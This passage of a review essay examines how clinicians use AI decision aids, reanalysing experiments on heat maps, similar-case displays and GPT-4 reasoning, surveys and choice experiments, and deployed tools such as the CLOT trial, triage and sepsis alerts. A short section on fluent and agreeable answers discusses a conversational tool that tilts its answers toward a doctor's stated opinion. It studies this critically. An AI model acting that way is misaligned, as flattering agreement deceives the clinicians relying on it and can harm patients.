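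Every physician in this experiment saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* made this comparison. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Some radiologists used AI that explained its output, and others used AI that did not. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8 per cent with explanations and 79.1 per cent without. Both groups found 90.4 per cent of the diseased lungs. If that figure is their sensitivity, specificity must have been about 77 per cent with explanations and 68 per cent without, so the whole benefit came from fewer false alarms. This fits the idea that a marked spot is easy to check and dismiss, whereas an explanation of an all-clear gives the doctor no spot to check.

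### Showing other patients with the same diagnosis

Similar cases might help a doctor notice wrong advice in a way that a box cannot. If a tool wrongly reports fluid around the lung and shows four confirmed examples, the doctor may see that her patient's X-ray looks different. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) built such a display in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. It retrieves images with the same label as the AI's diagnosis and leaves the doctor to compare them with the patient's.

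The experiment included 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians. Each judged 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four displays, and chose from 14 possible answers. The AI was correct on two thirds of the images.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

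Across all the images, accuracy was about 55 per cent with the examples and 52 per cent with the diagnosis alone. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and the effect of the AI's correctness did not differ significantly between displays. Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples gave the best results, but the 70 per cent they report as overall accuracy with the examples covers only the images on which the AI was right.

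The examples did not help when the AI was wrong, which is when they were most needed. Doctors were right in 27 per cent of these cases whether or not they saw the four example images, which should have looked unlike the patient's. Solomon and colleagues suggest that doctors fell back on their own expertise, because their accuracy was about the same as without AI. However, the patients' images were so hard that doctors working alone got only 24 per cent of them right, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed.

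Doctors rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 10, and the ratings changed little with the display, the difficulty of the image or whether the AI was right. With AI advice, doctors diagnosed about two thirds of the images correctly when the AI was right and about a quarter when it was wrong, so their confidence should have fallen sharply too. The steady ratings mean that doctors had little sense of which diagnoses were doubtful, and none of the explanations changed that.

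Solomon and colleagues also report that doctors who felt unsure were right about 30 per cent of the time with the examples, 15 per cent with the diagnosis alone and 10 per cent with the heat map. They count this as an advantage of the examples, but it could equally be a disadvantage, because unsure doctors ought to be wrong more often than confident ones, and a display is useful if low confidence reliably signals a mistake. The doctors also rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display may have changed which diagnoses they felt unsure about.

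### When a clinician disagrees with the heat map

In both chest X-ray experiments, physicians saw the explanation together with the diagnosis. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed the heat map before the AI's diagnosis. Twelve radiographers in the United Kingdom, all trained to write diagnostic reports, each judged 18 sets of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays. They gave their own opinion, saw a heat map, and then saw whether the AI classified the X-rays as normal or abnormal.

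The radiographers often thought the heat map highlighted the wrong area. In 144 judgements of heat maps where they had found an abnormality, they agreed fully with the highlighted area in 32, partly in 46 and not at all in 66. They agreed with the AI's diagnosis much more often, fully in 147 of 216 cases and not at all in only 23. An expert can therefore accept a model's diagnosis while considering the highlighted area irrelevant.

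Radiographers' trust was higher when they agreed with the heat map, and this association (a rank correlation of 0.58) was stronger than the one between trust and agreement with the diagnosis (0.37). The two correlations are hard to compare because radiographers rated trust after every image for the heat maps but only once per set of images for the diagnosis. Agreement was again the radiographer's own judgement, and there was no independent diagnosis to check whether the radiographer or the AI was right.

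Asked whether the AI's feedback would change their initial decision, the radiographers answered "yes" twice, "maybe" 35 times and "no" 179 times. Rainey and colleagues found no correlation between these answers and trust, and suggest that experts stay anchored to their first opinion. But in most cases the radiographers already agreed with the AI, so they had no reason to change their decision. Even if both "yes" answers came from the 23 cases of complete disagreement, the switch fraction would be 9 per cent, and that figure would be based on very few decisions.

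*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about AI explanations for TNM staging, which describes how far a cancer has spread. Explanations that let radiologists check individual lesions raised their confidence when the lesions matched what they had seen, and lowered it when the explanations exposed errors by the AI. An explanation that followed clinical reasoning produced the strongest trust but took more mental effort, while an abstract one often undermined trust. These are the radiologists' own accounts, so they show what the radiologists noticed but not how much their judgement improved.

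### Explanations that clinicians can explore

Doctors can do little with a static heat map except agree or disagree with it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a system that lets clinicians investigate further. It plots a patient's predicted risk over time, ranks the factors behind the latest prediction, and lets the clinician add any factor's history to the graph. It also compares the patient with others and uses a language model to write a short summary of the findings.

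Sixteen clinicians in China took part, including nurses and medical students. Thirteen worked in nephrology and estimated the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis, and three worked in obstetrics and estimated the risk of premature birth. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary digital record. Some started with AICare and others with the ordinary record.

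Clinicians were significantly more confident in their assessments with AICare (p = 0.018) and reported less mental workload (p = 0.023). Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy for eight of them:

| | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| All eight clinicians | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Five senior clinicians | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Three junior clinicians | 73.3% | 60.0% |

None of the differences was significant, and the juniors' apparent decline was from 11 right answers out of 15 to 9. The study was too small to show whether decisions improved enough to justify the higher confidence. It also compared the whole system with no AI, so the prediction alone might have raised confidence as much as the explanations did.

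Screen recordings from 12 participants showed that senior clinicians inspected the evidence more than juniors did. The seniors hovered over points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for the three juniors, and moved more often between past and current data. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification", meaning that experts examined the data to test the model's logic. The interviews partly support this interpretation, since one chief physician spent considerable time comparing the system's logic with her own. But cursor movements don't show whether a doctor was testing the model or struggling to read the graph, and several participants complained that the graph became cluttered.

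### Reasoning written by a language model

Language models can generate a prose explanation for any answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, released in 2023. All diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan.

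One group of radiologists saw a single AI diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. A third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were right most often. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI, 7.2 points higher than that of the group given little or no explanation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than that of the group given five diagnoses.

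Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, which they say helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But part of the gain may have come from the model giving more correct answers. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, and 15 when it gave a plain answer. Radiologists adopted right answers about 90 per cent of the time, so one more right answer could raise their average accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, more than half of the gain.

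Two further analyses address this problem, with different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had an advantage over the plain answer (p = 0.016). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, accuracy was 94 per cent with reasoning, 96 per cent with the list and 90 per cent with the plain answer, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The percentages are consistent with a subset of about eight cases, and GPT-4 was probably right about nearly all of them, so this comparison provides little evidence about catching its errors.

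How often radiologists followed wrong advice is more informative:

| Format | Final diagnosis matched GPT-4's wrong one |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| List of five (first diagnosis wrong) | 63–80% |

The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who read the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who read only the answer, so the reasoning did not visibly help them detect errors. They also accepted right diagnoses about equally often whether the reasoning was right (91 per cent) or wrong (94 per cent). If they were checking the reasoning, its mistakes should have made them more doubtful. Many probably recognised the right diagnosis without needing the reasoning.

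The list did worse than either alternative. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can seem complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. This is plausible, and Sakamoto's physicians had similar difficulty noticing a missing diagnosis. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in more cases with the list (seven) than with the plain answer (five) or the reasoning (four). The additional cases may have been ones where the wrong diagnosis was especially tempting.

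The experiment compared accuracy and agreement rather than confidence. But radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as similarly helpful, so their ratings did not show that the list was leading them to wrong answers.

### Recommendations, flags and tone

Most of the advice so far named a disease, but a system can also recommend an action, or describe what it has found and let the clinician decide what to do. In 2022, Adam and colleagues compared these two approaches using advice from deliberately biased systems. Clinicians and lay people read summaries of calls about men in a mental health emergency and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Biased recommendations led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of bias appeared as a flag for a risk of violence, it had no such detectable effect.

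A clinician who sees a flag must still decide how to respond to the risk, and this may let her apply her own judgement. But the decisions alone don't show how much people believed the flags, because someone who thought violence likely might still have sent a medical team.

An AI system can recommend the same diagnosis in a firm or tentative tone. Zhu and colleagues describe research by Calisto and colleagues in which junior clinicians benefited from assertive advice, while experts preferred suggestions that respected their autonomy. Nicolson and colleagues also cite work in which adapting an AI's assertiveness to the clinician's experience reduced errors and diagnosis time.

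A hospital should be careful about giving junior clinicians a more assertive tool on this basis. Less experienced clinicians usually lose the most accuracy when the AI is wrong, and a firm tone may make them more likely to accept its mistakes. Experts' preference for suggestions also doesn't show that suggestions improve their decisions.

Tone is easy to confuse with displayed certainty. "This is pneumonia" implies a higher probability than "consider pneumonia", so a doctor who reacts differently to the two phrases may be responding to the implied probability. An experiment could show both phrases beside the same stated probability, such as 80 per cent. Any remaining difference in the doctor's confidence in the advice would then come from the tone. The researchers would need to test each phrase with both right and wrong advice.

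### Fluent answers and agreeable ones

Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment is indirect evidence that length alone is not persuasive. The step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words and the list 209, compared with 63 for the plain answer, but only the list was associated with much more frequent agreement with wrong diagnoses. To test fluency, researchers would have to give doctors the same diagnosis and reasons in polished and in clumsy prose.

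A conversational system may also agree too readily with a doctor who includes her opinion in her question, such as "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" This could not happen in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers generated GPT-4's advice from the case before any radiologist had given an opinion.

A tool's agreement can be much weaker evidence when the doctor's opinion influences its answer. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 60 per cent and consults a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity. If the tool produces its answer independently and reports pneumonia, her estimate should rise to 87 per cent. Now suppose that the tool, given her opinion, changes half of its negative answers to positive ones. It then reports pneumonia for 95 per cent of patients who have the disease and 60 per cent of those who don't. Its agreement should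 now raise her estimate only to 70 per cent, and if it always agreed with her, her estimate should stay at 60 per cent.

An answer of "no pneumonia" should still lower her estimate from 60 to 16 per cent, because the tool's tendency to agree with her reduces negative answers by the same proportion in ill and healthy patients. A doctor who knew that her tool had this tendency should therefore give less weight to answers that match her view, but full weight to answers that contradict it.

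Researchers could measure how a doctor's first opinion affects a model's answers by asking the model about the same patients with and without that opinion in the question. They could then show doctors both kinds of answer and compare how confident each kind makes them with how often it is right.

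## Interviews, surveys and choice experiments

Interviewers can ask open questions and learn about features that researchers planning an experiment did not think to test. Researchers can use surveys to count how many clinicians hold an opinion. In a choice experiment, clinicians choose between hypothetical tools, and researchers use those choices to estimate how much of one feature clinicians would give up for another. All three methods rely on what clinicians think, remember or say they would choose, so none shows what a clinician does with a particular output.

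### Doctors using chest X-ray triage in Singapore

For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), Kuang, Fong and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore. Since January 2025, a commercial AI tool had labelled the clinic's chest X-rays normal or abnormal and displayed a heat map and a table of findings. Doctors could act on a "normal" result at once, and a radiologist reported on the X-ray by the next day. "Abnormal" X-rays went to a radiologist the same day.

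The doctors became more confident in the tool when its outputs matched their own readings or the radiologists' reports. Some asked for test results, and a briefing on the tool's performance reassured some of them. One doctor said a "normal" result was most likely correct because the tool's sensitivity was high.

That probability comes from the negative predictive value, the share of "normal" results that are correct, not from sensitivity alone. In local testing, the negative predictive value was 91.3 per cent, with a sensitivity of 93.2 per cent and a specificity of 71.7 per cent. These figures imply that about half the X-rays in the test were abnormal. If 30 per cent of a clinic's X-rays were abnormal, about 96 per cent of the same tool's "normal" results would be correct, but only about 59 per cent of its "abnormal" ones.

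Doctors complained that the tool flagged too many X-rays. The high number of flags was partly deliberate, because the clinic had lowered the tool's threshold to miss fewer abnormalities. Over ten weeks in 2025, the tool marked 410 of 587 X-rays (70 per cent) as abnormal. At its tested sensitivity and specificity, it would flag that many only if about 64 per cent were abnormal. If the true share was 30 per cent, its specificity in the clinic was only about 40 per cent. Kuang and colleagues did not measure the tool's accuracy in use, so the flags could also reflect an unusually ill group of patients.

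The interviews also revealed that the tool could not compare an X-ray with earlier ones, a problem the imaging experiments had not tested. It would mark a patch of pneumonia as abnormal even if the patch had shrunk since the last visit. Doctors found the heat map helpful when it highlighted one area but confusing when it highlighted many.

Doctors who were confident in reading X-rays found the tool more useful, while those less sure preferred to wait for the radiologist. Many accepted the tool because a radiologist would check every image anyway. A doctor who says she trusts a "normal" result may therefore be relying partly on the radiologist to catch any mistake the next day.

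The study covered one clinic during the tool's first months. One of the researchers had overseen the tool's introduction and attended the first two sessions, which may have discouraged criticism.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

The Singapore doctors judged a tool by whether it agreed with them. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists also trusted the AI far more when its diagnosis matched theirs. But a doctor who judges tools this way can end up preferring the less accurate one. Suppose she classifies 100 X-rays as normal or abnormal and gets 80 right. A tool that makes exactly the same mistakes agrees with her every time, although it is only 80 per cent accurate. A perfect tool disagrees with her on the 20 she got wrong, which are the cases where it could help her.

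If the tool's mistakes are independent of the doctor's, agreement does rise with the tool's accuracy:

Agreement = d × a + (1 − d) × (1 − a)

Here d is the doctor's accuracy and a is the tool's. How much she can learn from agreement depends on how good she is herself:

| Doctor's accuracy | Agreement with a 70% accurate tool | Agreement with a 90% accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 58% |
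| 80% | 62% | 74% |
| 95% | 68% | 86% |

A doctor who is right 60 per cent of the time would need hundreds of cases to tell the two tools apart. One who is right half the time could never tell them apart, because she would agree with any tool half the time.

Radiologists' reports are a better standard because radiologists are usually more accurate. However, a different doctor at the clinic reviewed the reports that arrived the next day, so the doctor who had sent a patient home after a "normal" result may not always have learned whether the radiologist agreed.

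### What prostate cancer specialists ask for

For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium, seven of whom had used AI in practice. The physicians discussed a planned tool to help interpret prostate MRI scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies. They wanted to assess such systems by their accuracy, error rates, false positives, negative predictive value and reproducibility, and wanted clinical validation before routine use.

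One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Physicians worried that a tool that always gives an answer creates an impression of certainty where they would consider several possibilities. Developers can design a tool to withhold uncertain answers, as some interviewees in Nix and colleagues' 2022 study wanted.

But physicians also saw AI as most valuable in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where they had the least confidence in its outputs. A tool that withheld uncertain answers might often give no answer in those cases. It would help only if the model were certain about some cases that physicians find ambiguous. Interviews cannot show how often that happens, but researchers could measure it by comparing the model's certainty with physicians' on the same scans.

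### A survey of Swedish breast radiologists

*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a survey of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, carried out in late 2021, on opinions about AI in breast screening. Of the society's 105 members, 47 replied. Twenty-five (53.2 per cent) would trust AI assessments of screening images to a high or somewhat high degree, 18 (38.3 per cent) were uncertain, and four would trust them to a low or somewhat low degree.

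The share of all members who would trust AI could be anywhere from 24 to 79 per cent, depending on how the 58 who did not reply would have answered. Nearly half the respondents had never used AI at work.

The comments show why so many were uncertain. One radiologist would trust AI on easy cases but not when the breast tissue was harder to assess, and another thought that only a few systems were good enough. Others wanted proof that a system performed at least as well as a radiologist, or wanted to test it on their own images. As in Singapore, some wanted the AI to compare new images with earlier ones. A single question about trust does not distinguish between these conditions, and Högberg and colleagues did not define "trust" for respondents.

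Two thirds of the radiologists thought they were competent to judge whether an AI assessment was correct, and their comments suggested that they saw overconfidence in AI as mainly a risk for inexperienced colleagues. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, however, wrong AI suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists.

Högberg and colleagues also asked which information would help radiologists decide how far to trust an assessment:

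| Information | Helpful to a high or somewhat high degree |
|---|---|
| How the system continues to learn after its introduction | 83.0% |
| Which data the developers trained it on | 76.6% |
| What in the image caused the risk score | 74.5% |
| How people labelled the training images | 74.5% |
| What would have to differ for another score | 59.6% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36.2% |

Respondents could ask for everything, because they didn't have to give up time, money or accuracy for any item. The list shows that few radiologists want to read code, but not whether they would accept a slower tool to get an explanation.

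### How researchers estimate a preference weight

A choice experiment makes clinicians trade one feature of a tool against another. In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) asked each of 114 German radiologists to choose ten times between two imaginary tools, with the option of taking neither. The tools differed in provider, task, diagnostic quality, time saved and price.

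The analysis assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount, its preference weight, to a tool's value, and that chance also affects each choice. If a radiologist picks one of two tools, A and B, then:

Probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

Suppose two tools are identical except that A finds abnormalities the radiologist would miss, while B finds only those the radiologist would find anyway. If 62 per cent of radiologists choose A, the formula gives a difference in value of ln(62/38), or about 0.49. The tools in the experiment differed in several features at once, so the software searched for the weights that made all the observed choices most likely.

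The last column of this table applies the formula to the published weights:

| Change in one feature | Gain in value | Share choosing the improved tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls from €9 to €3 per scan | 0.96 | 72% |
| Diagnosis is 50% faster instead of 10% | 0.83 | 70% |
| Tool marks lesions in routine scans instead of shortening MRI scans | 0.69 | 67% |
| Quality is better than the radiologist's instead of the same | 0.48 | 62% |
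| Provider is an AI start-up instead of a supplier of radiology software | 0.18 | 55% |

The provider had no significant effect. Von Wedel and Hagist calculated each feature's share of the total importance, excluding price: 38.0 per cent for time savings, 31.5 per cent for the task, 22.2 per cent for quality and 8.3 per cent for the provider. They concluded that radiologists cared more about saving time than about quality.

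That conclusion applies only to tools at least as good as a radiologist. Von Wedel and Hagist had planned to include worse tools, but removed them because the experts who tested the questions avoided them regardless of their other features. The results show that radiologists may value speed over a further gain in quality, but not that they would accept a less accurate tool to save time. None of the choices involved explanations or a display of the tool's certainty.

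### Accuracy weighed against explanations

A newer experiment included both worse accuracy and explanations. In *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, Lewandowska, Street and colleagues (2024) asked 82 professionals in Australia to choose 12 times between AI systems that outline healthy organs on scans before radiotherapy. Only nine were radiation oncologists, and most of the others were radiation therapists or medical physicists.

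| Feature | Compared with | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than manual outlining | Same accuracy | −3.58 |
| More accurate than manual outlining | Same accuracy | +1.15 |
| Basic explanations | No explanations | +1.46 |
| In-depth explanations | No explanations | +1.46 |
| Works without human approval | Needs approval | −0.84 |
| Built into existing software | Separate system | +0.97 |
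| Saves 60 minutes per patient | No time saved | +1.63 |

Explanations had a larger weight than an improvement in accuracy, but a loss of accuracy outweighed both. At these average weights, a person would choose a less accurate system with explanations over an equally accurate one without them only about 11 per cent of the time. If Lewandowska and colleagues had left out reduced accuracy, as von Wedel and Hagist did, explanations would have looked more important than accuracy.

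Lewandowska and colleagues also used a simpler model to convert the weights into time. On average, respondents would accept a system that took 59 minutes longer per patient in exchange for basic explanations, or 56 minutes longer for in-depth ones. These figures are rough because the simpler model gives every minute the same value. In the main analysis, the first 30 minutes saved added 1.16 to a system's value, and the next 30 added only 0.47.

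Respondents also differed in ways the averages don't show. When Lewandowska and colleagues sorted them into two groups by their preferences, the larger group (74 per cent) gave basic explanations a weight of 0.69 and in-depth ones no significant weight. The smaller group gave in-depth explanations a weight of 2.36 and saving time no significant weight. A product designed for the average respondent would suit neither group well. The sizes of the two groups are uncertain because the sample was 82 volunteers, many of them probably interested in AI.

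### Stated wishes and experimental results

Clinicians in Singapore, Belgium and Sweden all wanted evidence of accuracy. In the strep throat experiment, however, performance figures did not clearly raise clinicians' trust in the AI. The clinicians also trusted the AI less than their agreement with it suggested. In Behzad and colleagues' study of lay people, stating the AI's overall accuracy hardly improved decisions.

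Clinicians still have good reason to want these figures, because they need them to decide whether to use a tool at all. But a hospital that publishes them shouldn't expect its doctors to catch more of the tool's errors. The Belgian physicians asked for false positives and negative predictive value, which are more useful than overall accuracy because accuracy doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. None of the experiments described earlier isolated the effect of such figures by showing them to some clinicians and not to others who saw the same advice.

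The gap between what respondents want and what helps in experiments is wider for explanations. Three quarters of the Swedish radiologists wanted to know what in the image had caused a score, and the Australian respondents would give up almost an hour per patient for an explanation. In experiments, explanations sometimes improved diagnoses but did little to stop doctors from following wrong advice.

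Part of the gap may come from how researchers describe explanations. Lewandowska and colleagues defined a system's explanatory ability as giving "understandable, transparent, and trustworthy explanations". Respondents were therefore judging the value of explanations with these desirable qualities, while clinicians in experiments saw real explanations, which may have none of them.

Explanations may also help physicians judge how likely their diagnoses are to be correct, which accuracy scores don't measure. The trade publication DHInsights describes an experiment in which explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy beyond the AI's prediction alone, but physicians' confidence matched their correctness more closely when they saw the explanations. If other studies confirm this, doctors who see explanations could use their doubts to decide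 when to order another test or ask a colleague, even if their first diagnoses were no more accurate.

Clinicians may also want explanations for other people's benefit. Lewandowska and colleagues note that a doctor who does not understand an AI's decision may be unable to explain it to the patient. An experiment that measures only the doctor's diagnosis would not show whether an explanation helped the doctor talk to the patient.

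## Evidence from systems in clinical use

Hospital software often records whether a clinician opened, accepted or dismissed an AI system's advice about a real patient. Researchers can use these logs to see what clinicians did, whereas in interviews and choice experiments they can only ask. However, hospitals keep the logs to run a service rather than to measure clinicians' confidence.

Real use differs from most experiments. Few patients have the disease the tool is designed to detect, and clinicians consider the tool's advice alongside the examination, blood tests and colleagues' opinions. A wrong decision can injure someone, and clinicians use the same tool for months or years. Researchers have seldom studied clinicians under these conditions. In Jackson and colleagues' review, the only study that followed clinicians over time did so for two weeks.

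### Why most alerts about a rare disease are false

Experimenters usually include many ill patients, because an experiment with one ill patient in a hundred would take too long. In Bernstein and colleagues' X-ray experiment, half the patients had lung cancer, and 41 of the 49 "Abnormal" results were correct. As in the earlier pneumonia example, a larger share of a tool's alerts are false where the disease is rarer. If p is the share of patients who have the disease:

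Share of alerts that are false = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

An alert is correct only if the patient has the disease. When the disease is rarer, there are fewer correct alerts, but the healthy majority still triggers false alerts at the same rate.

The CLOT trial, reported in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023), tested a model that estimates a young patient's risk of developing a blood clot in hospital. The model updates its estimate every day and flags the patient when the risk reaches 2.5 per cent. In the control group, where the researchers did not pass on the flags, 58 of 8,710 admissions involved a clot. The model flagged 50 of these (a sensitivity of 86 per cent) and 882 admissions without a clot (a specificity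 of 90 per cent), so only about 5 per cent of the flagged admissions involved a clot.

The last row of this table corresponds to the trial, and the others apply the same sensitivity and specificity to more common conditions:

| Patients with the condition | Correct flags per 10,000 patients | False flags per 10,000 patients | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,310 | 510 | 11% |
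| 10% | 862 | 917 | 52% |
| 2% | 172 | 999 | 85% |
| 0.7% | 57 | 1,013 | 95% |

Calling these flags "false" is slightly unfair, because the threshold was 2.5 per cent and a flag means only that a clot is at least that likely. Of the flagged patients, 5.4 per cent had a clot, about eight times the rate in the whole control group. A doctor who fully believed the model should still expect about 95 of every 100 flagged patients to have no clot. If she reads each flag as a prediction that the child will have a clot, she will soon conclude that the model is useless.

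### Doctors who declined advice about blood clots

The trial ran at a children's hospital in Nashville from November 2020 to January 2022. In the intervention group, the model flagged 974 admissions. Haematologists worked on the trial only on weekdays, so they reviewed just 490 of these. They ruled out preventive blood thinners for 203, for reasons such as planned surgery or a high risk of bleeding. For the other 287, they recommended treatment to the patients' doctors in person or by telephone.

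The doctors started treatment in 74 cases (25.8 per cent) and declined in 213. Some who declined said the patient was about to go home, or that a central line (a tube that sits in a large vein and can cause clots) would probably come out within a day. In other cases another specialist had advised against treatment, and several teams feared bleeding.

None of these reasons was a doubt about the model's accuracy, but the doctors were giving them to the specialist who had just recommended the treatment and might not have volunteered such a doubt. They also never saw the model's percentage, so they were responding to a haematologist's advice as much as to the model's output. Walker and colleagues did not vary any feature of the model or measure anyone's confidence in it.

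Some of the refusals may have been good decisions. Clots developed in 4.2 per cent of the patients whose doctors declined and 9.5 per cent of those whose doctors agreed. Blood thinners are unlikely to cause clots, so the doctors may have chosen to treat the patients at higher risk. But there were only nine clots in one group and seven in the other, so the difference could be due to chance.

The intervention did not reduce clots. There were 77 in the intervention group and 58 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Walker and colleagues think it failed mainly because doctors so often declined the advice. Their figures don't support this very well, because only 16 of the 77 clots occurred among the 287 patients for whom the haematologists recommended treatment. Even if every doctor had agreed and the drug had prevented all 16, 61 clots would have remained.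 Of those 61, 55 occurred in patients whom the model had flagged but for whom the haematologists made no recommendation.

### Nurses who sort emergency patients

In triage, emergency department nurses assign each arriving patient a level of urgency. Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied an AI tool that recommends this level in three emergency departments of one US health system. The tool estimates the patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and converts these risks into a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level with reasons in plain language, and may choose a different level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data for an economic analysis.

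After the launch, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 per cent, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8 to 39.7 per cent. If the mix of patients stayed the same, nurses must have given at least one patient in nine a different level than they would have before. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed about 16 minutes of that 19-minute drop to the tool. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a news account of the study, adds that nurses using the tool were more attentive to patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care.

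Jackson and colleagues cite the triage study and the CLOT trial as cases where clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change. This is a fair description of most decisions in the CLOT trial, but it fits the triage study less well because the nurses' ratings changed so much, although shorter stays don't necessarily mean better health. The totals don't show how often individual nurses changed their minds when the tool disagreed with them.

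A log of accepted recommendations does not measure how much a tool changes decisions, because it also counts agreement that the tool did not cause. Hospitals can partly solve this problem by running the model for a few months without displaying its output. Suppose nurses choose the model's level for 60 per cent of patients while it is hidden and 70 per cent once they can see it. The log would show 70 per cent acceptance, but the display would account for only 10 percentage points. Comparing nurses who often agree with the tool with those who rarely do is less informative, since the best nurses may agree with a good tool without needing it.

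The three departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. A staggered launch can serve as a natural experiment, in which researchers study a change that a hospital made for its own reasons. If stays became shorter in all three departments in the same month, including departments that did not yet have the tool, the tool would not explain the change. But this launch varied only whether nurses had the tool. The recommended level and the reasons appeared together, so their effects cannot be separated, and Levin and colleagues report no measure of nurses' confidence.

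### Alerts for sepsis

In sepsis, inflammation throughout the body damages the organs. Early treatment matters, so many hospitals use software that alerts staff to possible cases. Staff respond to some of these systems far more than to others.

The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent test in which 12 per cent of the model's alerts were correct and it detected a third of the cases. These figures don't establish that staff had learned how rarely the alerts were right. They may come from different hospitals, and they don't show whether staff acknowledged the correct alerts. If staff had picked alerts at random, only about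 12 per cent of those they acknowledged would have been correct.

The commentary also reports that the model's success rate fell from 87 to 53 per cent when researchers used only data recorded before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A doctor who has just ordered the test gains little from such an alert and may ignore it even though she agrees. The commentary attributes the low response to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

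Clinicians responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that it produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of the alerts, and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of those they evaluated. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* attributes the high response rate to clinicians having come to trust the alerts. They may have, but an evaluation shows only that a clinician paid attention to the alert, and most evaluations did not confirm sepsis.

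Interviews are better evidence of trust here. Henry and colleagues spoke to 20 physicians and nurses at one of the hospitals in 2018 and 2019, after TREWS had been in use there for at least six months. All preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous alert, which followed fixed rules and kept flagging the same patients. They had learned what to expect from TREWS by seeing how it worked with different kinds of patient, and many used it because a colleague or head of department had recommended it. The interviewers came from the university that developed the system, which may have made the clinicians reluctant to criticise it.

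Most of the clinicians did not know how the model worked, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits. They did not think understanding the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at which factors had contributed most. Most of the Swedish radiologists, by contrast, wanted such explanations. The groups may differ because a doctor who receives a sepsis alert can go and examine the patient.

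After feedback from clinicians, the developers of TREWS made its alerts easier to check by having the system wait for a sign of organ damage before it alerted anyone. Henry and colleagues think this delay probably increased trust, because doctors tend to reject a warning they can't yet verify. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since every alert at the hospital was delayed in this way. The delay also shortens the advance warning that a prediction could provide.

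Henry and colleagues could not use the switch from the old alert to TREWS as a natural experiment because they had no records of the old alerts. Even with those records, they could not have attributed any change to a single feature, because the hospital replaced the model and the display together and also trained its staff.

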